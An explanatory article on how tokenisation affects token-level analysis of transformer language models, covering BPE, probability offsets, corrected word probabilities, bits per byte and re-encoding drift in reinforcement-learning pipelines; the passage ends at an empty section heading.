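# Token-level analysis of transformer language models, and how tokenisation shapes interpretability results

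## Tokens, positions and next-token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the entries of a fixed vocabulary, and each can be a word, a piece of a word, a character, a byte or a control symbol. Token-level analysis studies a model through the probabilities and activations it computes at each token. Activations are the internal vectors of numbers from which the model computes the probabilities. This analysis supplies much of the evidence in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

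People ask questions about words, names and sentences, but the measurements are made for each token, and tokens do not always match those units. The tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, may turn one word into a single token and the next into three. Another model's tokeniser may do the reverse.

### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding (BPE) as the most widely used tokenisation algorithm. BPE began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation because models of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, with no entries for new names or unusual German compounds.

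The procedure starts with single characters as the vocabulary. The program counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary and counts again. It never merges symbols across word boundaries. The tokeniser's developer chooses how many merges to make, and the final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one entry per merge.

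Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Their algorithm joins "r" to an end-of-word marker, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the marked "r". To handle a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and replays the merges in the same order. "Lower", which is not among the four words, becomes the subwords "low" and "er". This split falls between two meaningful parts, but the algorithm chooses merges by frequency alone, so many splits do not. For example, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, divides " autoregressive" into " aut" and "oregressive".

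GPT-2's tokeniser starts from bytes instead of characters. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a starting set covering all of Unicode would need more than 130,000 symbols before the first merge, whereas there are only 256 possible bytes. They also found that plain BPE wasted vocabulary on near-duplicates such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred merges between different categories of character, except for spaces. A space can therefore join the word after it, which shortens token sequences considerably because each space between words would otherwise need its own token.

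GPT-2's tokeniser and the many built like it have several entries for what a reader takes to be one word. "table", " table" and "Table" can be different tokens with unrelated ID numbers. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that " her", "Her", " Her" and " HER" are all separate entries in GPT-2, though training gives such variants similar vectors. A word at the very start of a text, where no space precedes it, also gets a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. The Calvin demonstration switches on an option that silently adds a space before the first word, so "Alice" enters the model as " Alice". Two researchers who type the same prompt with different settings can therefore be studying different inputs.

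### One text, many token sequences

Because the merges run in a fixed order, a BPE tokeniser always returns the same tokens for the same text, called the canonical tokenisation. Other token sequences can usually spell the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of " cat". The vocabulary may contain " cat" as one entry, but also the space, "c", "at" and "cat", and any chain of these that spells the string is valid. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, each of which may or may not be a token boundary, so there are up to 2 to the power n − 1 sequences. That allows at most eight for the four characters of " cat" and vastly more for a sentence.

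*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) represents the possible tokenisations of a string as a graph. Each node is a place in the string, and each edge is a token that leads from one place to a later one. Every path from start to end is a valid tokenisation, and the canonical tokenisation is one of these paths.

Retokenisation replaces the canonical token path with another path for the same text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) gives the example of "probable", which can be entered as one token or as "prob" and "able". The bytes are the same either way, so an experimenter can change the tokens the model receives without changing the wording, grammar or meaning, which is not possible with a paraphrase or a typing error.

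### Special tokens and the chat template

Some vocabulary entries, called special tokens, mark structure rather than represent ordinary text. They can mark the start of a text (the beginning-of-sequence, or BOS, token), its end, or the boundary of a turn in a conversation. A chat model needs them because, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, every such model only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template is the fixed pattern of special tokens and text that turns a list of messages into that one sequence.

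Suppose a user types "Hi there!". In one common format, the chat template produces a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the message, a marker that closes the turn and another line break. To prompt a reply, the software then adds a second opening marker and the word "assistant". Without these, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The last token before the reply therefore belongs to the template, and the model predicts the reply's first word from that position, several tokens after the end of the user's message.

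Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different chat-format markers even though they share a base model. Hugging Face also warns that a common mistake is to let the tokeniser add a BOS token when the template already contains one, which hurts the model's performance. The extra token also shifts every later token one position to the right, which matters to anyone recording activations.

### One prompt through the model

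GPT-2's tokeniser splits the prompt "The model is autoregressive" into five tokens: "The", " model", " is", " aut" and "oregressive". The model receives these as a list of integers, in which " is" is 318. Each integer is a row number in the embedding table, a grid of trained numbers with one row per vocabulary entry. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a tutorial on fast.ai, illustrates this with a vocabulary of 65 characters, which gives a table of 65 rows. The table in the smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The model looks up the row for each token and adds a vector that encodes the token's position.

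These sums are the first state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the original embedding plus the output of all the layers so far. Layers don't overwrite the stream, but a layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a researcher can record one vector before the first layer and one after each layer, which makes 13 per position and 65 for five tokens.

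Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several heads that run side by side. At position i, a head does the following:

- It computes a query vector from the residual stream at i, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at every position up to and including i.
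- It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives one score per position, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
- It sums the value vectors in proportion to the weights, passes the result through a further matrix and adds it to the stream at i.

The calculation at position i uses no later positions. This restriction is called causal attention, and it is important for split words. At position 4, the model has access only to "The model is aut". Its activations there would be identical if the text went on to "autoreceptor", provided the tokens up to that point were the same. Both pieces of "autoregressive" are first available at position 5, so detokenisation, the process by which a model combines the pieces of a split word into one representation, cannot happen sooner. A researcher who records activations at " aut" will therefore miss the model's representation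 of the whole word.

The vector at a position also contains information about earlier tokens, which attention adds from the first layer onward. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about tokens other than the current one.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. Each score is a dot product between the final vector and a vector that belongs to that entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With z_i for the logit of entry i:

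p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The logarithm of this is the log-probability:

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A token's log-probability is zero if the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Its negative is called the surprisal. A logit on its own has no fixed meaning, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In an example run from *Deep Dive Into GPT-2*, two vocabulary entries have logits of −104.70 and −105.57. Despite these large negative values, their probabilities are about 0.0010 and 0.0004, and the ratio of the probabilities depends only on the gap of 0.87 between the logits. Comparing raw logits from different positions is unsafe because the second term of the formula changes from position to position.

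Softmax never returns exactly zero, so a model assigns some probability to every non-canonical tokenisation of a text, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out. Common practice scores only the canonical tokenisation, which usually leaves out little of the probability. In the experiments of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), the canonical tokenisation was the most likely one, and its probability was very close to the text's total.

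### The prediction sits one place to the left

The model produces a full set of logits at every position, not just the last. *Transformers for software engineers*, a Made of Bugs post by a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, explains that the logits at position t predict token t + 1. This holds even for a transformer with no layers. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

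The table works through the prompt. GPT-2 does split the long word this way, but the predictions and figures are invented to show the arithmetic, which uses natural logarithms.

| Position | Token | Predicted next token | Log-probability of the prediction | Log-probability of the token that came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The" | " first" | −3.91 | −7.82 (" model") |
| 2 | " model" | " is" | −2.12 | −2.12 (" is") |
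| 3 | " is" | " a" | −2.30 | −9.21 (" aut") |
| 4 | " aut" | "oregressive" | −0.51 | −0.51 ("oregressive") |
| 5 | "oregressive" | "." | −1.05 | none yet |

The model's probability for "oregressive" comes from row 4, where the token is " aut". Row 5 holds the prediction for whatever follows the prompt. In general, the log-probability of token t comes from the logits at position t − 1. The usual mistake is to look it up at position t. This raises no error, because every vocabulary entry has a logit at every position, and the result is an ordinary-looking negative number. But that number is the log-probability of a second "oregressive" straight after "autoregressive". Most software also numbers positions from zero, so the row numbers in a table like this one are already one higher than the array indices, and it is easy to correct for one shift and forget the other.

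The same slip can spoil an explanation of a model's behaviour. An explanation of why GPT-2 chose "oregressive" must cover the computation at " aut", one position before the word was complete. The blog post *interpreting GPT* gives a real example, from a longer sentence about GPT-3. At " aut", the most likely next token read from GPT-2's middle layers was "oreceptor", and in later layers it was "oregressive".

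Five tokens also yield only four scores. No token comes before "The", so no row predicts it unless a BOS token is added at the start.

### Three comparisons

Researchers put these measurements to use by comparing them, and tokenisation interferes differently depending on what they compare.

Comparisons within a prompt are between positions, for example to find which word the model gave the lowest probability, or where some piece of information first appears in the activations. In the table, the tokens with the lowest and highest probabilities are two halves of the same word, "autoregressive", so a statement about the whole word needs a rule for combining its tokens' probabilities. The first position is a separate problem because in many models it is an attention sink, which draws a large share of attention regardless of the text.

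A researcher changes part of a prompt, often a single word, and then compares the two runs or copies activations from one into the other. If " large" replaces " autoregressive", which takes up positions 4 and 5, and the tokeniser has a single token for " large", every later token moves one position earlier. Position 4 also holds a whole word in one prompt and a fragment in the other.

Different models usually use different tokenisers, so an average log-probability per token divides by a different count for each model. Meister avoids this by reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text in bytes, a number that is the same for every tokeniser. Activations have no such common unit. The smallest GPT-2 has vectors of 768 numbers and GPT-3 has vectors of 12,288. If two models split a sentence in different places, researchers must also decide which positions correspond before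 comparing activations.

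## Deriving word and text probabilities from token probabilities

Researchers often want the probability of a word. They may ask how surprising "car" was in a sentence, or whether a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after a singular subject. They derive the answer from the token probabilities, starting with the chain rule, which makes the probability of a run of tokens the product of each token's probability given everything before it:

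P(t_1, …, t_n) = P(t_1) × P(t_2 | t_1) × … × P(t_n | t_1, …, t_(n−1))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the invented figures for "The model is autoregressive", the token " aut" had a log-probability of −9.21 and "oregressive" had −0.51. Their sum is −9.72, which is a surprisal of 14.0 bits (dividing by 0.693 converts natural logarithms to bits).

The chain rule gives the exact probability that the text continues with these tokens, whatever follows them. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, call this a prefix probability. The probability of the whole word must also account for the word ending there.

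### When the space comes first

GPT-2 and most later models attach the space to the front of a word, so the token " car" doesn't show where the word ends. If a vocabulary contains " car", "s" and "pet" but has no single token for " cars" or " carpet", then the words "car", "cars" and "carpet" all start with the token " car", and the model's probability for that token covers all three. A researcher who treats it as the probability of "car" overestimates how likely that word is, and counts part of the same probability again when multiplying the token probabilities for "carpet".

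Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove with an extreme case that such word probabilities can add up to more than one. If a model is certain that the next token is " mat" and that "ron" follows it, the product rule gives "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2.

The fault also distorts comparisons. GPT-2 splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the product for "matron" can never exceed the product for "mat", even in "I was a matron in France", where "matron" fits better. In "I was a mat in France", part of the surprisal that belongs to "mat" is counted at " in" instead, because the very likely "ron" takes up much of the probability at that position.

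### The correction

Pimentel and Meister derive the correct probability of a word in context from the definition of conditional probability. It is the probability that a text starts with the context followed by the word, divided by the probability that it starts with the context. Both probabilities must include only whole-word matches.

Let c be the tokens of the context and w the tokens of the word. Let B(x) be the total probability, after the tokens x, of all vocabulary entries that begin a new word, plus the probability that the text ends. The probability that a text starts with the context as whole words is

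P(c) × B(c)

and the probability that it starts with the context followed by the whole word is

P(c) × P(w | c) × B(c, w)

P(c) cancels in the division, which leaves

p(word | context) = P(w | c) × B(c, w) / B(c)

To correct a word's probability, the researcher multiplies the usual product of token probabilities by the probability that a new word starts right after the word, then divides by the probability that a new word starts right after the preceding context. Suppose the product for " car" is 0.02. After " car", the model assigns a total probability of 0.7 to tokens that begin a new word and 0.3 to continuations such as "s" and "pet". After the preceding context, it assigns 0.98 to tokens that begin a new word. The corrected probability is 0.02 × 0.7 / 0.98 = 0.0143, which raises the surprisal by about 0.49 bits, from 5.64 to 6.13.

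The corrected values add up to one. Summing P(w | c) × B(c, w) over all possible words gives the probability that a new word begins, because each continuation that begins a new word has exactly one first word and is therefore counted once. Adding the probability that the text ends gives B(c), and dividing by B(c) gives one.

The correction needs no extra run of the model, because B(c) comes from the probabilities at the last token of the context and B(c, w) from those at the last token of the word. But it needs the full distribution at both positions, so a researcher who saved only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the text can't apply it afterwards.

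Over a whole sentence the corrections nearly cancel, because the factor that multiplies one word's probability divides the next word's. Oh and Schuler, who derived the same formula independently, note that the sentence's probability changes only by a factor equal to the probability of the final space. The corrections do change how the sentence's surprisal is divided between its words. When two candidate words, such as "is" and "are", are compared after the same context, the denominator is the same for both, so the correction affects the comparison only through the probability of a boundary after each word.

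Some tokenisers need a different formula. In the toy example of Sennrich and colleagues, the marker sits at the end of a word. With such a tokeniser, the plain product is already correct because the last token marks the end of the word. However, some of these tokenisers leave out the marker before punctuation or at the end of a text, and those cases need a correction. Tokenisers that mark the beginnings of words often leave the first word of a text unmarked. For that word, the denominator becomes the total probability of the unmarked entries. Spanish words after "¿" may need similar treatment.

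The researcher also has to decide what counts as a word. If only spaces separate words, "room," with its comma is a different word from "room". If punctuation also separates words, the comma is one of the entries that can follow a finished word, which makes B(c, w) larger.

### Effects on reading-time studies

Psycholinguists had been using the uncorrected values for years. Pimentel and Meister list several affected studies, including some of their own. According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal take longer to process, so researchers measure how much a model's surprisals improve regressions that predict reading times.

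Pimentel and Meister repeated such an analysis on four English reading-time datasets with GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models released in 2023. The correction improved the predictions slightly. For the smallest GPT-2, the measure of predictive power rose from 3.47 to 3.63 on the Provo dataset and from 1.06 to 1.07 on Dundee. Few gains were significant for a single model, but across all models together they were significant on each dataset. The pattern was the same in seven other languages. In a separate analysis of English, the correction weakened the correlation between a word's length and its surprisal. The correction did not change the original studies' conclusions in either analysis.

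Oh and Schuler studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to parse them wrongly at first. In the invented example "When the guests left the room turned quiet", the reader takes "the room" as the object of "left" and has to revise at "turned". A comma after "left" prevents the mistake, and the garden-path effect is the extra reading time without the comma.

To convert surprisal into milliseconds, Oh and Schuler fitted regressions to 995,814 reading times for ordinary sentences. The predictors were the surprisal of the word and of the two words before it, plus word length, frequency and position. They then used the regressions to predict reading times for 24 garden-path items and their controls. The correction lowered the predicted garden-path effect at each of the two words after the critical word. The change was significant in every comparison except the one for GPT-2 Large at the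 second of these words.

The change comes from the boundary before "turned". GPT-2 gives a high probability to a comma directly after "room", so a plain space is unlikely there. If the comma has probability 0.9, its absence adds about 3.3 bits of surprisal. The correction moves those bits from "turned" to "room". Earlier studies had found that surprisal predicts much smaller garden-path effects than people show, and the correction widens that gap.

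In a further experiment, Oh and Schuler used two of the same datasets as Pimentel and Meister to test Pythia models of different sizes at different stages of training. The correction worsened the fit to reading times, especially for models trained on about 256 to 1,000 batches. Oh and Schuler suspect that the two teams' results differ because their regressions had different baseline predictors.

The case for the correction rests on the proof, so the disagreement doesn't weaken it. A miscalculated surprisal can still happen to track human reading times well. For interpretability work, the more useful finding is that the correction is large at clause boundaries where the model gives punctuation a high probability, and in models with too little training to predict word boundaries well.

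### Summing over tokenisations

The derivation above assumes that the model gives no probability to non-canonical tokens. In fact it gives them some, so the full probability of a text S is a sum over every token sequence T that spells it:

P(S) = Σ P(T), over all T that spell S

Computing the sum directly is feasible only for short texts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* proves that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers instead estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw token sequences from a convenient distribution Q, divide the model's probability for each sequence by its probability under Q, and average the results. The estimate is right on average if Q can produce every sequence in the sum, but it is precise only if Q is close to the model's own distribution over those sequences.

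In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) argued that the full sum is the fairer measure, because scoring one tokenisation mixes the quality of the model with the quality of its tokeniser. They trained English and German models on news and estimated the sum from 128 tokenisations of each test document, drawn from a tokeniser that assigns probabilities to different splits. They reported perplexity per word, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal of a word in bits. On English news like the training data, using the sum lowered perplexity only slightly, from 22.62 to 22.56. The largest improvement for English was 1.9%, on abstracts of scientific papers, and the largest for German was 0.9%, on web text.

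A percentage change in perplexity corresponds to a different percentage change in surprisal. For the abstracts, the drop in perplexity from about 179 to 176 lowers surprisal by only 0.03 bits per word, out of roughly 7.5.

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) presents a sampler that works with any tokeniser. It divides the text into blocks, mostly single words, and lists up to 128 tokenisations of each block. The language model scores these given the tokens already chosen, and the sampler picks one with probability proportional to its score before moving to the next block. A text of 500 blocks can therefore need 64,000 evaluations for one sample, compared with a single pass for the ordinary method, and the paper uses 30 samples per text.

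They tested the smallest GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. The table gives some of their results in bits per character, which is the total surprisal divided by the number of characters.

| Text | Model | Canonical tokens only | Estimated sum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | GPT-2 | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.30% |
| English Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 1.108 | 1.103 | 0.45% |
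| English Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.023 | 1.003 | 1.99% |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.23% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.10% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.31% |

A few words have errors much larger than the average. For 90% of the blocks in the Wikipedia text, the canonical tokens had more than 99.9% of the probability among the block's tokenisations. For 0.7% of the blocks, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", they had less than half, so the canonical score overstates the word's surprisal by about one bit or more. Researchers who study individual rare technical terms should check for this error, but it can usually be ignored in averages over ordinary prose.

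*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* removes the leak by keeping only canonical sequences and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. This reduced the surprisal of held-out text by about 1% or less in three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Meta's open Llama 3 models. The total leak can still be large. For the smallest GPT-2, rescaling lowers surprisal by the same 1.9 bits on every text, which implies that the canonical probabilities of all texts up to 1,024 tokens long add up to only about 0.27. The model has hundreds of chances to pick a non-canonical token in a long sample, so the tokens it generates often differ from those a researcher gets by re-encoding the text.

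*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect than these when it summed over the most probable tokenisations of a Wikipedia text. Surprisal under Llama-3.2-1B fell by about 16%, from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte, and it fell by similar amounts under three larger models. The paper's explanation is that the most likely tokenisation of the text was often not the canonical one.

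The test covered only 4,000 bytes. Over that length, the difference is nearly 500 bits, so the other tokenisations together would have to be about 2^500 times as probable as the canonical one. That is hard to reconcile with the work on canonical encodings, which also used Wikipedia text and Llama 3 models. The evidence for small effects comes from far more text and several methods, so it is the better guide until someone explains the discrepancy.

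### Prompts that end inside a token

Tokenisation causes much larger errors when a researcher splits a text into a prompt and a continuation. The tokeniser must end a token where the prompt ends, even if the full text has no token boundary there.

*TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), a study of tokenisation in software that serves models to coding agents, gives an example from the Llama-3.1-8B tokeniser. The word " pipeline" is one token, but if the prompt stops after " pipe" and "line" arrives separately, the result is two tokens.

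Suppose a researcher gives a model a prompt ending in " pipe" and looks up the probability of "line" as the next token. This value will be far too low as an estimate for "pipeline", because the word appeared in the training data as the single token " pipeline". The model's probability for the word is the one it assigns to that token one position earlier, before " pipe" is in the input. For the same reason, the activations recorded at " pipe" come from an input that makes "pipeline" very unlikely.

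A trailing space has the same effect. Vieira and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it gave the next token " one" a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, so its surprisal rose from 0.03 bits to about 21. The most likely continuation became "ills of the world are seen". The canonical tokenisation has no separate token for that space, which is part of the token " one", so the model received an input unlike its training data. A test prompt that ends with a space after "Answer:" has the same problem.

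When the researcher already knows the continuation, the simplest precaution is to tokenise the whole text at once and then find the boundary among the tokens. Retokenising only a few characters on either side of it is not always safe. Zhang and Cao found counterexamples to every fixed-distance rule they tried, because the handling of digits, spaces and line breaks can change tokens further back.

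Token healing is a common workaround for generating text. The software removes the last token of the prompt and then allows only next tokens that start with the removed characters. This repairs the proverb, because " one" starts with the removed space. It fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2 splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Removing "l" leaves the fragment " wor", and the most likely token that fits is "l" again, so GPT-2 goes on to produce "Hello, worlwide".

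The exact remedy is to condition on the characters of the prompt and leave its tokenisation open. Vieira and colleagues define the covering of a prompt as the set of token sequences that spell the whole prompt and reach its end only with their last token, which may run past it. For "Hello, worl" the covering has 36,608 members. One of them, "Hello" + "," + " world", has 98% of the total probability. The probability of the next character then takes three steps:

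- Add up the probabilities of all sequences in the covering of the prompt.
- Do the same for the prompt with the candidate character added.
- Divide the total for the longer string by the total for the prompt.

This calculation correctly gives "d" as the most likely character after "Hello, worl". In the "pipe" example, the covering includes both " pipe" and " pipeline", so the probability of "line" is correct.

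A covering can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the K most probable groups of sequences at each step. Raising K above 8 hardly reduced the error. Llama-3.2-1B processed 65 bytes per second on one graphics processor at K = 8, and 5 at K = 128. The method is practical for a set of test sentences but slow for a large collection of text.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that a token-level model has an equivalent byte-level model, which assigns each string the same probability as the original. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) works with next-character probabilities and shows how to recover next-token probabilities from them. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) presents ByteSampler, which generates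 text byte by byte and matches the original model except for the probability the original places on invalid token sequences.

Pimentel and Meister note that one can also compute a word's probability from character-level probabilities, by adding up the probabilities of the word followed by each character that could end it. For ordinary words in a fixed text, their correction needs much less computation. The character-level methods are worth the extra computation when the span of interest starts or stops inside a token.

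### Bits per byte

A model's average surprisal per token, or the perplexity calculated from it, is the usual summary of how well it predicts a text. Between models with different tokenisers, this average can rank them the wrong way round. Suppose two models score the same 100 characters of plain English:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 20 | 25 |
| Average surprisal per token | 3.0 bits | 2.5 bits |
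| Perplexity per token | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Total surprisal | 60 bits | 62.5 bits |
| Bits per byte | 0.600 | 0.625 |

Model A's total is 2.5 bits lower, so it gives the text a probability 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as high as Model B does. Model B has the better per-token score only because its tokeniser cuts the text into more pieces, and each piece is easier to predict.

Bits per byte, the measure that Meister reports, ranks the two models correctly:

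bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

Most software reports the average loss per token in natural logarithms. Multiplying this by the number of scored tokens and dividing by 0.693 (ln 2) times the number of bytes in those tokens converts it to bits per byte. If one model has a BOS token and the other doesn't, the second model has no score for its first token, so the comparison should start from a later character at which both tokenisers have a boundary.

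Chirkova and colleagues divide a text's log probability by its number of characters, and Cao and Rimell divide it by the number of words separated by spaces. The choice of unit doesn't change how two models rank on the same text, but it does affect comparisons between languages, because the common UTF-8 encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for most Urdu letters and three for most Chinese characters.

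Bits per byte is normally computed from the canonical tokenisation alone, so it slightly overstates the surprisal, by a different amount for each model. The 4% gap between models A and B is larger than most of these errors, but a 1% gap on tweets or Basque text would not be safe to interpret without an estimate of the sum over all tokenisations. Bits per byte also describes only the text as a whole. To find which words the two models predict differently, a researcher has to compare their log-probabilities word by word, and some of the differences may come from which words each vocabulary holds as single tokens.

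## Token probabilities recorded from models in use

The calculations so far assume that the researcher has the exact tokens the model processed. When a model runs in a product or a training system, the software often keeps only the text. Anyone who later wants probabilities or activations has to tokenise that text again, and may get different tokens.

### Re-encoding drift

Models sometimes sample non-canonical tokens, but decoding the output into text removes them from the record. If another program re-encodes that text, it gets the canonical tokens, so any scores it computes are for a sequence the model never produced.

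Dong and Qin (2026) cite the example of "HAVING" in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*. The model samples "H" and then "AVING", but the tokeniser encodes the stored text as "HAV" and "ING". The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

| | Tokens | First token | Second token | Product | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | "H", "AVING" | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 6.4 bits |
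| Re-encoded | "HAV", "ING" | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.297 | 1.8 bits |

The re-encoded record makes the model's choice look 4.6 bits less surprising than it was. Both versions have two tokens, so comparing their lengths would not reveal the error. If the model had sampled "T" and "he", re-encoding would give the single token "The" and move every later token one position earlier. The scores of later tokens can also change, because the model computes them from a different sequence.

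This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program grades the model's answers and the trainer raises the probability of the tokens in the better ones. A trainer that receives only text adjusts the probabilities of the wrong tokens. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 post from vLLM, which is software that runs models on servers, named the problem and described a remedy. The server can now return the token IDs of both the prompt and the reply, so nobody has to reconstruct them. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* says never to re-encode decoded tokens. LMSYS (2026) calls the same principle Token-In-Token-Out.

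For an agent, a model that calls tools and continues from their results, storing only the reply's IDs is not enough, because the agent's software may send earlier replies back as text with each new call, so drift can also enter the model's input. The software may reapply the chat template or reformat a tool call slightly, and either can change the text itself. In test cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying the template preserved the text in only 2 of 6 conversations, and reformatting tool calls preserved it in none of 9.

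Dong and Qin measured how often re-encoding the same text changes its tokens. They sampled 2,048 answers from each of four open models in each of three settings. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, re-encoding changed the tokens in 5.2% of answers to school mathematics problems in chat format and 4.1% without the chat template. No other combination of model and setting exceeded 0.39%. At most 0.08% of the sampled tokens differed in any setting. Of the 274 stretches of tokens that differed, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in 8.

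These rates are lower than the probability that the smallest GPT-2 assigns to non-canonical text over 1,024 tokens. The answers in Dong and Qin's study had at most 200 tokens, and their sampler excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which probably removed many non-canonical choices. A system that samples longer texts without this cut-off could produce more non-canonical text.

### Effect on a training update

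Dong and Qin also measured how much a change of tokens affects training when the text and its grade stay fixed. From one saved state of the model, they computed three updates:

- one on a batch of eight answers with the tokens as sampled
- one on the same answers with selected tokens split in two
- one on eight different answers to problems of the same kind

Each update is a vector of changes to the trained parameters. For two updates u and v, the distance is

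c(u, v) = ‖u − v‖ / (½(‖u‖ + ‖v‖))

and the ratio R is the average distance between the first and second updates, divided by the average distance between the first and third. An R of 1 means that splitting the tokens moves the update as far as replacing the whole batch.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition, splitting one random token per answer, or about one token in 25, gave an R of 0.556. Splitting the earliest possible token gave 0.715, and splitting the latest gave 0.433. Splitting a third of the tokens raised R to about 0.95. R also rose with the share of split tokens in two Qwen3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest values. Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Training all the weights lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511.

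The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch. Their alignment was 0.145 when a third of the tokens were split, on a scale from 0 (no shared direction) to 1 (identical changes). Changes caused by replacing the batch had an alignment of about 0.01. Errors with a shared direction can add up over a training run instead of averaging out, but Dong and Qin measured the alignment only within single saved states.

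Dong and Qin then trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of answers, with a tenth of the tokens split for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 pairs, and its average lead was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Their preregistered analysis drops pairs in which the model with original tokens scored below 10%, and gives a lead of 2.9 points (interval 1.0 to 4.6). They give more weight to the first figure because that exclusion removes two pairs in which the model with split tokens won.

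They split at least 3% of tokens, nearly 40 times the highest share that re-encoding changed in their own samples. Real re-encoding also mostly merges tokens rather than splitting them. The experiment therefore shows that an update is sensitive to tokenisation, but not how much re-encoding harms it in practice. The harm could well be small for the models tested. Storing the IDs is still worthwhile because it removes the error completely, and a study of single surprising tokens could otherwise select the very positions where the record is wrong.

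### Engine mismatch

Two programs can also assign different probabilities to identical token IDs. In the usual reinforcement learning setup, as Yao, Liu and colleagues describe it, a fast engine such as vLLM generates the answers and separate software such as FSDP trains the model. The two programs do the same calculation with different code and sometimes at different numerical precision.

Small rounding errors in the logits can noticeably change token probabilities. The 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds a logit between 16 and 32 to the nearest multiple of 0.125. The error can reach 0.0625, and an error that large changes the ratio between that token's probability and another's by about 6%. According to *vLLM V0 to V1*, a ServiceNow AI post about moving a training system to a new version of vLLM, the last gap between the two programs came from the logit calculation. The trainer used 32-bit precision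 for it, and the generating engine had to do the same.

Trainers can correct for engine mismatch by weighting each token by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, with a cap on the weight. This requires both programs to score the same tokens, so it can't be applied directly to re-encoding drift. Dong and Qin prove a stronger limit for a simplified model that keeps a separate table of probabilities for each tokenisation. Suppose the model samples the string "ab" and training makes it more likely. If every two-letter string is one token, the update changes the logits of "ba" and "bb" by different amounts unless they were equally likely, so the ratio of their probabilities changes. If every letter is a token, the update doesn't change the probabilities that follow "b", so the ratio stays the same. Only weights of zero make the two results agree. A real network shares its parameters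 between tokenisations, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Researchers see the same mismatch when they log probabilities from a server and record activations with other software. They should compare the token IDs first. If the IDs differ, the cause is re-encoding or a change in the text. If the IDs match but the probabilities differ, the two programs may be using different precision settings or different weights. During training, the weights can differ because the engine generating the text can be several updates behind the trainer.

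### Words with and without a leading space

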